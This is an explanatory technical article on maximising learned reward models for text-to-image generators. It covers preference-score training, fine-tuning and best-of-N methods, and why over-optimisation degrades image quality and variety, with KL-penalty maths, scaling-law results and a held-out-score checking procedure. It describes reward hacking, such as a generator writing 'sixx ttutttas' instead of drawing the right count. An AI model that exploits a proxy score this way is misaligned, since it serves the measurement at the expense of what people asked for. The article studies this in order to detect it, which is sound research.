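# Trade-offs between reward score and image quality when maximising a learned reward for generated images

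## Reward models for images and the ways to maximise them

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces an image from a written prompt. Developers first train it on very large collections of captioned images, so that its output resembles those images. They usually also want images that people would choose, so they then adjust the generator, or the single image it is about to output, to score highly on a reward model. A reward model is a second network that takes an image, usually together with its prompt, and returns a number meant to predict human preference.

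Maximising a learned reward nearly always raises the reward score, but it doesn't always improve the images. They may look better, but they may also look less real, or become so alike that a user who asks for ten pictures gets nearly the same one ten times. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the model turns noise into an image, what data the score is based on, and exactly what the developers changed.

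### From noise to image

Most current image generators are diffusion or flow models, which start from an array of random numbers, called noise, and turn it into an image over a series of denoising steps. In each step, the network runs once on the current noisy image, and the sampler uses its output to remove part of the noise.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set out rectified flow, the variant behind many recent models. In training, one takes a real image $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$ and mixes them:

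$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The network receives $x_t$, the time $t$ and the prompt, and learns to predict $v = x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise at $t=1$ and subtracts a small multiple of the predicted $v$ at each step until $t=0$. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open model used for testing in much of the recent research, takes 40 steps by default. Older diffusion models mix image and noise in different proportions, but Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiffusionNFT* that this stepping rule is equivalent to DDIM, a standard deterministic sampler for those models.

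The number of function evaluations (NFE) is the number of times the generator network runs for one delivered image. Forty steps require 40 evaluations. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique, roughly doubles that because it runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then amplifies the difference.

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the image once the weights, prompt and sampler settings are fixed. The same seed (the number used to generate the noise) therefore always produces the same image, and all variation among images for one prompt comes from the starting noise. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so two runs from the same starting noise produce different images.

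### How a reward model learns from comparisons

For most preference scores, annotators choose between two images for the same prompt rather than grading each image. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest sets of such choices, with 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images. Some of the comparisons came from the choices of Midjourney users. For the rest, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair on aesthetics, match with the prompt and overall coherence. To take part, these annotators had to judge correctly at least 16 of 20 pairs that professional artists had labelled.

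The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a score. The reward model gives image $x_1$ the score $r_1$ and image $x_2$ the score $r_2$, and the probability that a person prefers the first, for prompt $c$, is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the network to reduce $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it assigns to the image that people chose. $P$ is 50% when the two images have equal scores, 73% when the chosen image scores 1 higher and 95% when it scores 3 higher.

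The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next, would not change any predicted choice. A score of 22 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and averages over two different sets of prompts are not comparable. One also needs to know the scale on which the model was trained before putting published scores into the formula. Some papers print an HPSv2 score as 0.28 and others as 28. A lead of 0.05 on the first scale would give a probability of 51%, while the same lead, written as 5 on the second scale, would give 99%.

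Annotators also disagree about which image in a pair is better. By Ma and colleagues' measure, agreement averaged 59.9% in an earlier dataset, HPDv2, and 76.5% in their own. Their model predicts a mean and a spread for each score to reduce the effect of disputed pairs.

### The scores in common use

Aesthetic Score is a small network on top of CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It rates images from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. CLIPScore measures how closely CLIP's encoding of the image matches its encoding of the prompt, and uses no preference data. ImageReward builds on a similar encoder, BLIP, and is trained on annotators' comparisons.

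PickScore and HPSv2 start from the same CLIP variant and differ mainly in their data. According to the appendix of *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), PickScore's comparisons come from a web app whose users generated and rated their own pairs, while HPSv2's come from annotators who compared images for prompts that its makers had assembled. Recent papers mostly report a later release, HPSv2.1. HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) and adds good photographs to the comparisons.

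Other rewards use vision-language models more directly. UnifiedReward analyses the image and then outputs a score, while DeQA derives a quality score from the probabilities of particular answer words. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. Developers now also combine different types of reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a preference reward with rubric rewards, which score an image against stated criteria.

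Zheng and colleagues computed six of the scores on one set of prompts, DrawBench. The middle column below gives the range over four base models (generators not yet trained to maximise a reward): SDXL, SD3.5-M with guidance, the larger SD3.5-L, and FLUX.1-Dev. The last column shows SD3.5-M after fine-tuning with DiffusionNFT, Zheng and colleagues' own method.

| Score | SD3.5-M without guidance | Four base models | SD3.5-M after DiffusionNFT |
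|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.13 | 5.36 to 5.71 | 6.01 |
| CLIPScore | 0.237 | 0.285 to 0.295 | 0.293 |
| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 1.49 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 to 22.91 | 23.80 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.204 | 0.274 to 0.288 | 0.331 |
| UnifiedReward | 2.02 | 2.93 to 3.27 | 3.49 |

HPSv3 has a wider scale. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark of 12,000 prompts, average scores range from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors, with SDXL at 8.20. SD3.5-M scores about 4.1 on DeQA.

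Small differences in score matter. The four base models lie within 0.57 of each other on PickScore, while fine-tuning changed SD3.5-M's score by 1.46. That experiment used fine-tuning to raise PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1, the optimised scores. The other three, the held-out scores, were not used in training and so serve as a check.

Papers report scores on different scales. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) gives SD3.5-M a CLIPScore of 27.99, which is roughly the table's 0.285 multiplied by 100. The base model in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) has a CLIP score of about 36, which the factor of 100 does not explain. The generator, the prompts and the version of CLIP all affect the score. Even with the same model and prompts, UnifiedReward for SD3.5-M is 3.03 in Zheng and colleagues' table and 3.33 in Liu and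 colleagues', so a gain can only be safely judged against the baseline in the same table.

All these scores often disagree with human preferences. On Ma and colleagues' test pairs, HPSv3 gives the higher score to the image people preferred in 76.9% of cases, PickScore in 65.6%, HPSv2 in 65.3%, Aesthetic Score in 59.9% and ImageReward in 58.6%. CLIP, at 48.6%, does no better than chance. These pairs favour HPSv3, which Ma and colleagues also developed. On pairs from PickScore's own web app, HPSv3 leads PickScore by less, with 72.8% against 70.5%.

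### Fine-tuning the generator

The first family of methods changes the generator's weights so that later images tend to score higher. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between estimating a policy gradient and differentiating through the sampling process.

Policy-gradient methods borrow from reinforcement learning. They treat denoising as a chain of decisions, in which each step chooses the next, slightly cleaner picture and the reward arrives only for the finished image. DDPO opened this line for diffusion models in 2023. Flow-GRPO brought a newer algorithm, GRPO, to flow models in 2025, and had to solve a problem first: a deterministic sampler tries nothing new. Liu and colleagues replaced it during training with a stochastic one that keeps the same distribution of pictures at every time $t$. For each prompt they then generate a group of images with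 rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ and compute for each image its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The update makes the steps that led to images with above-average reward more likely, and the steps that led to images with below-average reward less likely. It doesn't need the derivative of the reward, so the reward can be anything that returns a number. One example is GenEval, a rule-based test that uses an object detector to check whether the image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counted more than 200 papers that had followed Flow-GRPO by early 2026.

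The other approach, which DRaFT and AlignProp took in 2023, is to backpropagate through the reward. The reward model and each denoising step are differentiable, so the chain rule gives how each weight should change to raise the score. Zheng and colleagues call this highly effective, but note that it requires a differentiable reward. They also note that long chains of steps use so much memory, and produce such unstable gradients, that in practice one can tune only the last, low-noise steps.

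DiffusionNFT generates images, scores them, and then runs ordinary denoising training on the finished images, pulling the model towards those with above-average rewards and away from the rest. It doesn't fit neatly into either route. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, from October 2026, uses DiffusionNFT as its training algorithm.

### Maximising the score at generation time

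The second family of methods leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses extra computation on each image. Best-of-N, the simplest, generates N images from N noises and keeps the one with the highest score. Search methods use intermediate scores to decide which candidates to develop further. Because the noise determines the image, noise optimisation treats the reward as a function of the noise and adjusts the noise by gradient steps to raise the score.

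Ma and colleagues' own procedure, CoHP, is an example of search. It first tries four generators on a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average HPSv3 score. That generator then produces a batch of images, and the best one, with noise mixed back in, becomes the starting point for the next batch. Over four rounds of this second stage, the score rose from 11.59 to 12.84, and a fifth round added nothing.

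Fine-tuning uses its extra compute before the model is released to users. Each pass of DiffusionNFT's data collection generates 48 groups of 24 images, or 1,152 images, and training takes many passes. Afterwards, generating an image takes no more compute than before, and with DiffusionNFT it takes less because the tuned model works without guidance. Generation-time methods don't train the generator, but they need extra compute for every delivered image. Best-of-16 with 40 steps takes 640 evaluations instead of 40, not counting guidance or the scoring of 16 images. Each step of noise optimisation usually requires a whole generation plus a backward pass through it. The time budget, meaning the time or NFE allowed for one delivered image, therefore constrains generation-time methods far more than fine-tuning.

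Some methods use a learned reward twice, first to fine-tune the generator and then to steer individual images during generation. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) does both with a critic, a network trained to predict the final reward from a noisy, half-finished image.

### Reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking or, for search, verifier hacking, occurs when the optimised score rises while what it is meant to measure gets worse. Definitions differ in scope. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as scores increasing while people judge the images to be of lower quality or to show undesirable patterns. Liu and colleagues count a decline in either quality or diversity. Their wider definition is more useful because a person who looks at one image at a time cannot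 notice that the images are near copies of each other.

Fidelity is how far individual images are free of artefacts and resemble their reference images. Diversity is how much images differ from one another, within one prompt or across prompts. Liu and colleagues' experiments on SD3.5-M show that one can fall without the other. When they trained for GenEval alone, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95, while DeQA dropped from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.44. This is a loss of fidelity that a quality score can detect. When they trained for PickScore, every per-image score in their table improved, with DeQA rising slightly to 4.16 and ImageReward to 1.24, but the outputs converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

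They repeated both runs with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised distribution of images has moved from the base model's. GenEval accuracy again reached 0.95, with DeQA at 4.01, and the PickScore run kept its variety but scored 0.1 points lower. This suggests that the same score can come with different amounts of damage. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, however, runs with and without the penalty showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards.

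Images lose fidelity in recognisable ways that vary with the reward. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images piece by piece instead of denoising them, on several rewards in turn. Training on HPS, a human preference score, produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated, unrealistic colour. Rewards for matching the prompt produced simple scenes around one central object. Bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head appeared under every reward they tried. Liang and colleagues found missing or simplified backgrounds when they trained for GenEval, which is unsurprising, since its detector checks the objects and the background adds nothing to the score.

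Lost diversity is harder to see, because each picture may be attractive. A prompt for a dancer might return the same pose and framing on every seed. Liang and colleagues also describe styles, colours and visual templates that recur across prompts under preference rewards. Some symptoms, such as a blank white background, belong to both losses. That background is normal in a product photograph but a fault in a street scene, and when it appears behind most subjects, the set has also lost variety.

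Best-of-N selection leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but it still optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. When Ma and colleagues ran CoHP with PickScore instead of HPSv3, the selected images were oversaturated and no longer matched their prompts consistently.

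## Why a higher reward can cost quality and variety

Images can get worse as the reward rises, for two separate reasons. First, the average score is highest when the generator makes only its best-scoring image, so variety falls even if the reward model is perfect. Second, the highest-scoring images include many that the reward model overrates, and the harder a method optimises, the more of these it produces. A better reward model reduces the harm from overrated images but does not prevent the loss of variety.

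### Concentration on the best-scoring image

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that plain reward maximisation removes variety. Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the generator produces image $x$ for prompt $c$, and let $r(x,c)$ be the image's reward. Plain maximisation looks for the $p$ with the highest expected reward,

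$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x,c)] = \int p(x \mid c)\, r(x,c)\, dx$$

This is a weighted average of scores. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, and it equals that value only when all the weight lies there. The optimum is therefore

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \delta(x - x^*), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x r(x,c)$$

where $\delta$ means that the single image $x^*$ has all the probability. If several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal, including one that uses only one of them.

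The argument holds no matter how good $r$ is. Suppose $r$ measured exactly how much people like each possible picture of a dancer, and the best picture scored only slightly higher than the second best. A model that maximised $r$ would still never generate the second best.

Jena and colleagues call this result the inevitability of reward hacking. DRaFT's developers had earlier blamed deficiencies in the reward models, but when they randomly switched off more than 95% of the reward model during training, the images collapsed anyway. The lemma still applies in that case because the score, averaged over the random switching, is another fixed reward. Both explanations can be right, since extra limbs and garish colours require a faulty reward but images can lose variety without one.

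The lemma assumes a distribution that can take any shape. A real network has limited weights and training time, so it may never reach the optimum, and Jena and colleagues don't prove that it does. But they observe severe collapse even with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only small additions to its weights. After they tuned SDXL on PickScore, six seeds for an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn gave high-scoring pictures with almost no variation in pose or background. The lemma also covers only images for one prompt. A style that recurs across prompts needs a further cause, such as a feature that the reward model scores highly whatever the prompt.

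Diversity can fall well before collapse. *WTF?!* (2026) penalises the distance that images move instead of the KL divergence. Raising the weight on the reward from 10 to 40 increased HPSv2 by 0.023 and lowered two diversity measures by 0.022 and 0.013.

### A penalty for leaving the base model

The usual way to prevent full concentration is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x,c)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x \mid c)}\right]$$

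The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the base model. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{base}}(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals $\beta \log Z(c) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the solution. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this "tilted" distribution $p^*$ as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

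The solution multiplies each image's base probability by a factor that depends on its score. If one image scores 1 point more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 55 at $\beta = 0.25$. An image the base model never makes stays at probability zero. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward, so if the scores are 100 times larger, $\beta$ must be too to have the same effect.

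An invented example shows both causes. Suppose a base model makes three types of image for some prompt. Plain images have a reward of 1 and a true quality of 1. Good images have a reward of 2 and a true quality of 3. The third type is rare and has a reward of 3 but a true quality of 0. These images might be over-sharpened and have unnatural lighting, two faults that *NormGuard* (2026) lists for models optimised on PickScore or HPS.

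| $\beta$ | Plain | Good | Overrated | Mean reward | Mean true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (base model) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1.31 | 1.57 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 1.95 | 2.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 2.63 | 1.04 | 2.68 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4.61 |

True quality rises at first because the reward model correctly ranks good images above plain ones, so probability moves from plain to good, and the overrated type is too rare to matter. But that type has the highest score, so its share grows fastest and it eventually dominates. True quality peaks at 2.11, near $\beta = 0.55$, and then falls below its starting value. The mean reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

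If the reward model were perfect and scored the three types 1, 3 and 0, good images would already make up 99.9% of the output under the same penalty at $\beta = 0.25$. Mean quality would be almost 3, but concentration alone would remove nearly all the variety between types.

### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

Best-of-N has no $\beta$, but the number of candidates plays the same part, and one can calculate how far it moves the output. Rank all the images that the base model could make for a prompt by their reward, and let $u$ be the share of them that a given image beats. For a single random image, $u$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ images, its density is $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence from the base model is then

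$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 1.84 nats for $N = 16$ and 5.91 for $N = 1{,}000$. With 16 candidates, half of the delivered images come from the top 4.2% of the base model's output by reward. With 1,000, half come from the top 0.07%.

The formula is exact when no two images have the same reward. Otherwise it is an upper bound, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) explains. The bound can be far above the exact divergence, which levels off in examples from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) while the formula's value keeps growing with $N$. This also happens with the three image types above, where the divergence can't exceed 4.61 nats however large $N$ becomes.

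Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of $N$, doubling the number of candidates adds at most 0.69 nats. Best-of-N therefore stays fairly close to the base model, but true quality can still fall sharply. In the invented case, mean true quality is 2.55 with 16 candidates, 1.58 with 64 and almost zero with 1,000, because a batch of 1,000 almost certainly contains at least one of the overrated images.

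The case also shows that equal rewards don't imply equal quality. Best-of-16 reaches a mean reward of 2.15. A tilted model with the same mean reward has a true quality of only 1.97, even though it is closer to the base model (1.12 nats, against 1.29 for best-of-16). The tilted model reaches that reward by producing a larger share of overrated images, while best-of-16 has almost eliminated the plain ones.

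### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same pattern in language models. Human judges would have cost too much to use at every stage of optimisation, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised against a proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

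The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast quality improves at the start, and $b$ how strongly the errors reduce it. For best-of-N, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$, so halving $b$ doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $N = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

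Gao and colleagues discuss four kinds of error and use two of them to explain the shape of the curve. The first is random noise. If the proxy reward equals true quality plus noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of each point gained in proxy score is a real gain in quality. The proxy is then too optimistic, but true quality still rises. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why true quality falls rather than flattens, which the researchers attribute mainly to unfamiliar outputs. Optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and its scores for these answers no longer track quality. For example, longer answers may have been better within the training data, yet become worse once they exceed any length found there.

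KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model than best-of-N did for the same improvement. They also point out that a model can change in ways that increase the divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

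The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that fine-tune a language model directly on preference pairs. When GPT-4 judged the outputs, the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026, from a model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two limits apply. A move of $K$ nats can raise the expected true reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data set the other limit: $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which only a fraction $p$ suit a given prompt, and the best of so many draws lies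 only so far above the average. Together,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Optimising beyond $K \approx \log(pM)$ brings no further gain. Because this limit is logarithmic, ten times as much preference data raises it by only about 2.3 nats.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from these labels. The highest true reward each proxy could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. This fit explained 97 to 99% of the variation with error-free labels and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

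The theory puts a ceiling on the true reward but doesn't by itself predict that the true reward will fall. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data, and maximising that score can't lower the expected true reward. The fall comes from proxies that give confident but wrong scores to answers for which there is little evidence.

No one appears to have published the equivalent curve for image generators, with true quality plotted against KL divergence. Jena and colleagues plot reward against divergence for two Stable Diffusion models, but they use the learned reward, so the plot can't show where true quality starts to fall. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) come closest, in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*. For each prompt they generated 16, 64 and 256 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and selected the best by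 each of five rewards. The images with the highest BLIP-2 score got worse as the number of candidates grew, and some of CLIP's top choices looked less realistic. These are sample images from an old generator, so they support the direction of the effect but can't show where true quality peaks.

Kim and colleagues also collected human labels for 27,500 images, which help explain the difference between the rewards. For prompts that asked for a specific number of objects, BLIP-2 ranked a matching image above a non-matching one only 56.5% of the time, compared with 73.1% for PickScore. When a reward is this close to chance (50%), maximising it soon selects more for the reward's errors than for real quality.

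### Known errors of image reward models

Optimisation can enlarge some of a reward model's errors until they are easy to see. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the reward came from a vision-language model that checked whether an image matched a prompt for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of learning to count. One image showed eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas".

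Other errors come from the people who supply the comparisons. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked participants to rank sets of four supposedly AI-generated faces and then rate each face's attractiveness. Two of the faces in each set were real photographs. The researchers compared only those two, which they assumed to be equally faithful, so that differences in image quality couldn't explain the ranking.

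The 47 participants in the analysis tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both when they were asked about "image fidelity/quality" ($p = 0.0018$) and when they were asked about aesthetic preference ($p = 0.0006$). The effect was weaker under the fidelity wording ($p = 0.028$), so careful instructions reduce it but don't remove it.

Reward models reproduce this tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes one at a time in 100 face images, which gave 16,000 images, and compared the strength of each edit with the change in score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and a fourth preference model, MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30), whose annotators' instructions stressed fidelity and match with the prompt. It wasn't among the top five for the study's controls, CLIP and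 Aesthetic Score. HPSv3 scores also correlated with attractiveness in two sets of real photographs (0.35 in both), which suggests that its result isn't solely due to the editing tool making more convincing attractive faces.

A model meant to predict what people choose can reasonably score attractive faces higher, but it is a mistake when this preference overrides the prompt. The researchers gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 steps of noise optimisation on HPSv2.1, producing 5,000 images with each generator. For PixArt-α, the reward rose from 0.284 to 0.348, while attractiveness, which a separate classifier rated from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, the reward rose from 0.282 to 0.309 and attractiveness from 0.49 to 0.69. The optimised images scored as better matches for the prompt even though they showed attractive faces.

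These shifts are large for a fairly weak bias. Across ordinary face images from five generators, the correlation between attractiveness and the preference scores was only 0.07 to 0.35. Selection and gradient steps can turn a weak tendency into a dominant one because they repeatedly push in whatever direction raises the score. The same bias also reduces variety. After fine-tuning on preference rewards, the generated faces became noticeably younger and more often female. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias, since it is in the labels. Once researchers have identified the bias, they can correct for it. Subtracting a term that depends on attractiveness reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images from 0.33 to 0.09.

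Reward models can also give lower scores to images that are arguably better. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how CLIP and BLIP learn to match images with captions. An image contains information that the prompt describes and information that it doesn't, such as texture, lighting and background. In the paper's approximation, the CLIP score is the information the image shares with the prompt, divided by a term that grows with all the information in the image. Once an image covers the prompt, extra detail mostly increases the divisor, so the score drops. This is an argument by analogy, not a derivation, but it would explain why optimising for some rewards removes backgrounds.

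To test the idea, they generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo from plain prompts and from versions that a language model had enriched with detail. The images from the richer prompts scored lower on five of six existing measures:

| Score | Plain prompt | Enriched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP image-text matching | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
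| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.555 | 6.780 |

The drop is clear for CLIP and BLIP matching but negligible for HPSv2 and PickScore. On separate test pairs, PickScore scored the image from the enriched prompt higher than the ordinary one in 75% of cases, compared with 53% for CLIP. Ba and colleagues also built their data set on the assumption that the enriched images were better, without a direct vote on these pairs. The finding is therefore strongest for rewards that mainly measure the match between image and text, and is weak evidence against preference models in general.

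Fine-tuning gives firmer evidence. When the researchers trained the same generator to maximise CLIP's score, its accuracy on GenEval fell from 0.69 to 0.13 and its Aesthetic Score fell from 6.29 to 5.18. They also trained a version on a new reward that scores the image without the prompt and favours the enriched images. Across 300 prompts, ten annotators preferred this version to the untuned generator 71% of the time and to a version trained on PickScore 62%.

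## Checking a gain with scores that were not optimised

The optimised score can't show when the images start to get worse, so the easiest check is to compute other scores on the same images. If PickScore rises throughout a training run but a test of prompt match starts to fall halfway through, the second half of the run probably did some harm. This check needs no annotators, but it works only if the other scores don't have the same errors as the optimised one.

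### The procedure

1. Before training, choose the held-out scores and write down how large a drop would count as a warning. Anyone who picks from eight scores afterwards can nearly always find some that rose.
2. Fix a few hundred prompts that aren't in the training data, with a few seeds for each. Use the same prompts and seeds at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training), so that each image has a direct counterpart from the base model.
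3. Generate the images at every checkpoint, starting with the base model, and compute all the scores.
4. Plot each held-out score against the training step, and then against the optimised score. The first plot shows when the scores part. The second makes it possible to compare methods that learn at different speeds.
5. Find the checkpoint after which a held-out score falls. Resample the prompts many times to see whether the fall persists, and look at images from before and after it.

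The same steps work for generation-time methods, with the number of candidates or gradient steps in place of the training step.

The held-out scores should include at least one preference score other than the optimised one, one measure of prompt match, such as GenEval, and one question-answering score, in which a vision-language model answers questions about the image. VQAScore is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. TIFA and DSG split the prompt into several smaller questions, so they also show which parts of the prompt the image doesn't match. A quality score such as DeQA is a useful addition, because an ugly image can still match its prompt. None of these scores can detect a loss of variety, as Liu and colleagues' PickScore run showed.

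Many developers stop training when the optimised and held-out scores diverge. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that early stopping avoids the collapse but does not remove its causes. Early stopping also means the held-out score is no longer an independent check, because keeping the checkpoint with the highest held-out score is a form of best-of-N selection, applied to checkpoints instead of images. The final comparison therefore needs another score that was not used to choose the checkpoint.

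### Putting the scores on one scale

PickScore typically changes by a point or two and HPSv2.1 by a few hundredths, so their raw curves can't share an axis. There seems to be no standard conversion, but a simple one is to divide the average change by the base model's usual spread:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean}\,(r_{\text{tuned}} - r_{\text{base}})}{s_{\text{base}}}$$

Each difference compares two images with the same prompt and seed, and $s_{\text{base}}$ is the typical standard deviation of the score among base-model images for one prompt. A value of 1 means the tuned images score, on average, one standard deviation higher than the base model's. Another option is the share of prompts on which the tuned image scores higher, which is easier to explain but can't show further gains once it is close to 100%.

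Papers often print only averages, in which case the effect of a familiar technique can serve as a unit for measuring other changes. Zheng and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on PickScore alone and also scored the base model with and without guidance. The last column below divides the trained model's change from the guided base model by the gain from guidance.

| Score | Base, no guidance | Base, with guidance | After training on PickScore | Change, in units of the guidance gain |
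|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 | 24.03 | +0.92 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.204 | 0.279 | 0.315 | +0.48 |
| UnifiedReward | 2.02 | 3.03 | 3.40 | +0.37 |
| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.85 | 1.29 | +0.31 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.13 | 5.36 | 6.17 | +3.52 |
| CLIPScore | 0.237 | 0.285 | 0.270 | −0.31 |
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.26 |

Training raised all the preference scores but undid about a quarter to a third of the improvement in prompt match from guidance. The figure for Aesthetic Score is large partly because guidance hardly affects that score, which is a weakness of using the effect of guidance as the unit.

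The choice of baseline matters even more. Training started from the model without guidance, and every score in the table, including CLIPScore and GenEval, rose relative to that model. The losses appear only relative to the guided model, which is the fairer baseline because it is what a user would otherwise run.

### Four rewards on one generator

Hong and colleagues ran this check on Janus-Pro-1B, the 1-billion-parameter version of their generator. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model called ORM that judges how well an image matches its prompt, and a combination of HPS and the detector. During training they tracked HPS, Aesthetic Score, PickScore, DeQA, the detector's score, ORM, VQAScore and UnifiedReward.

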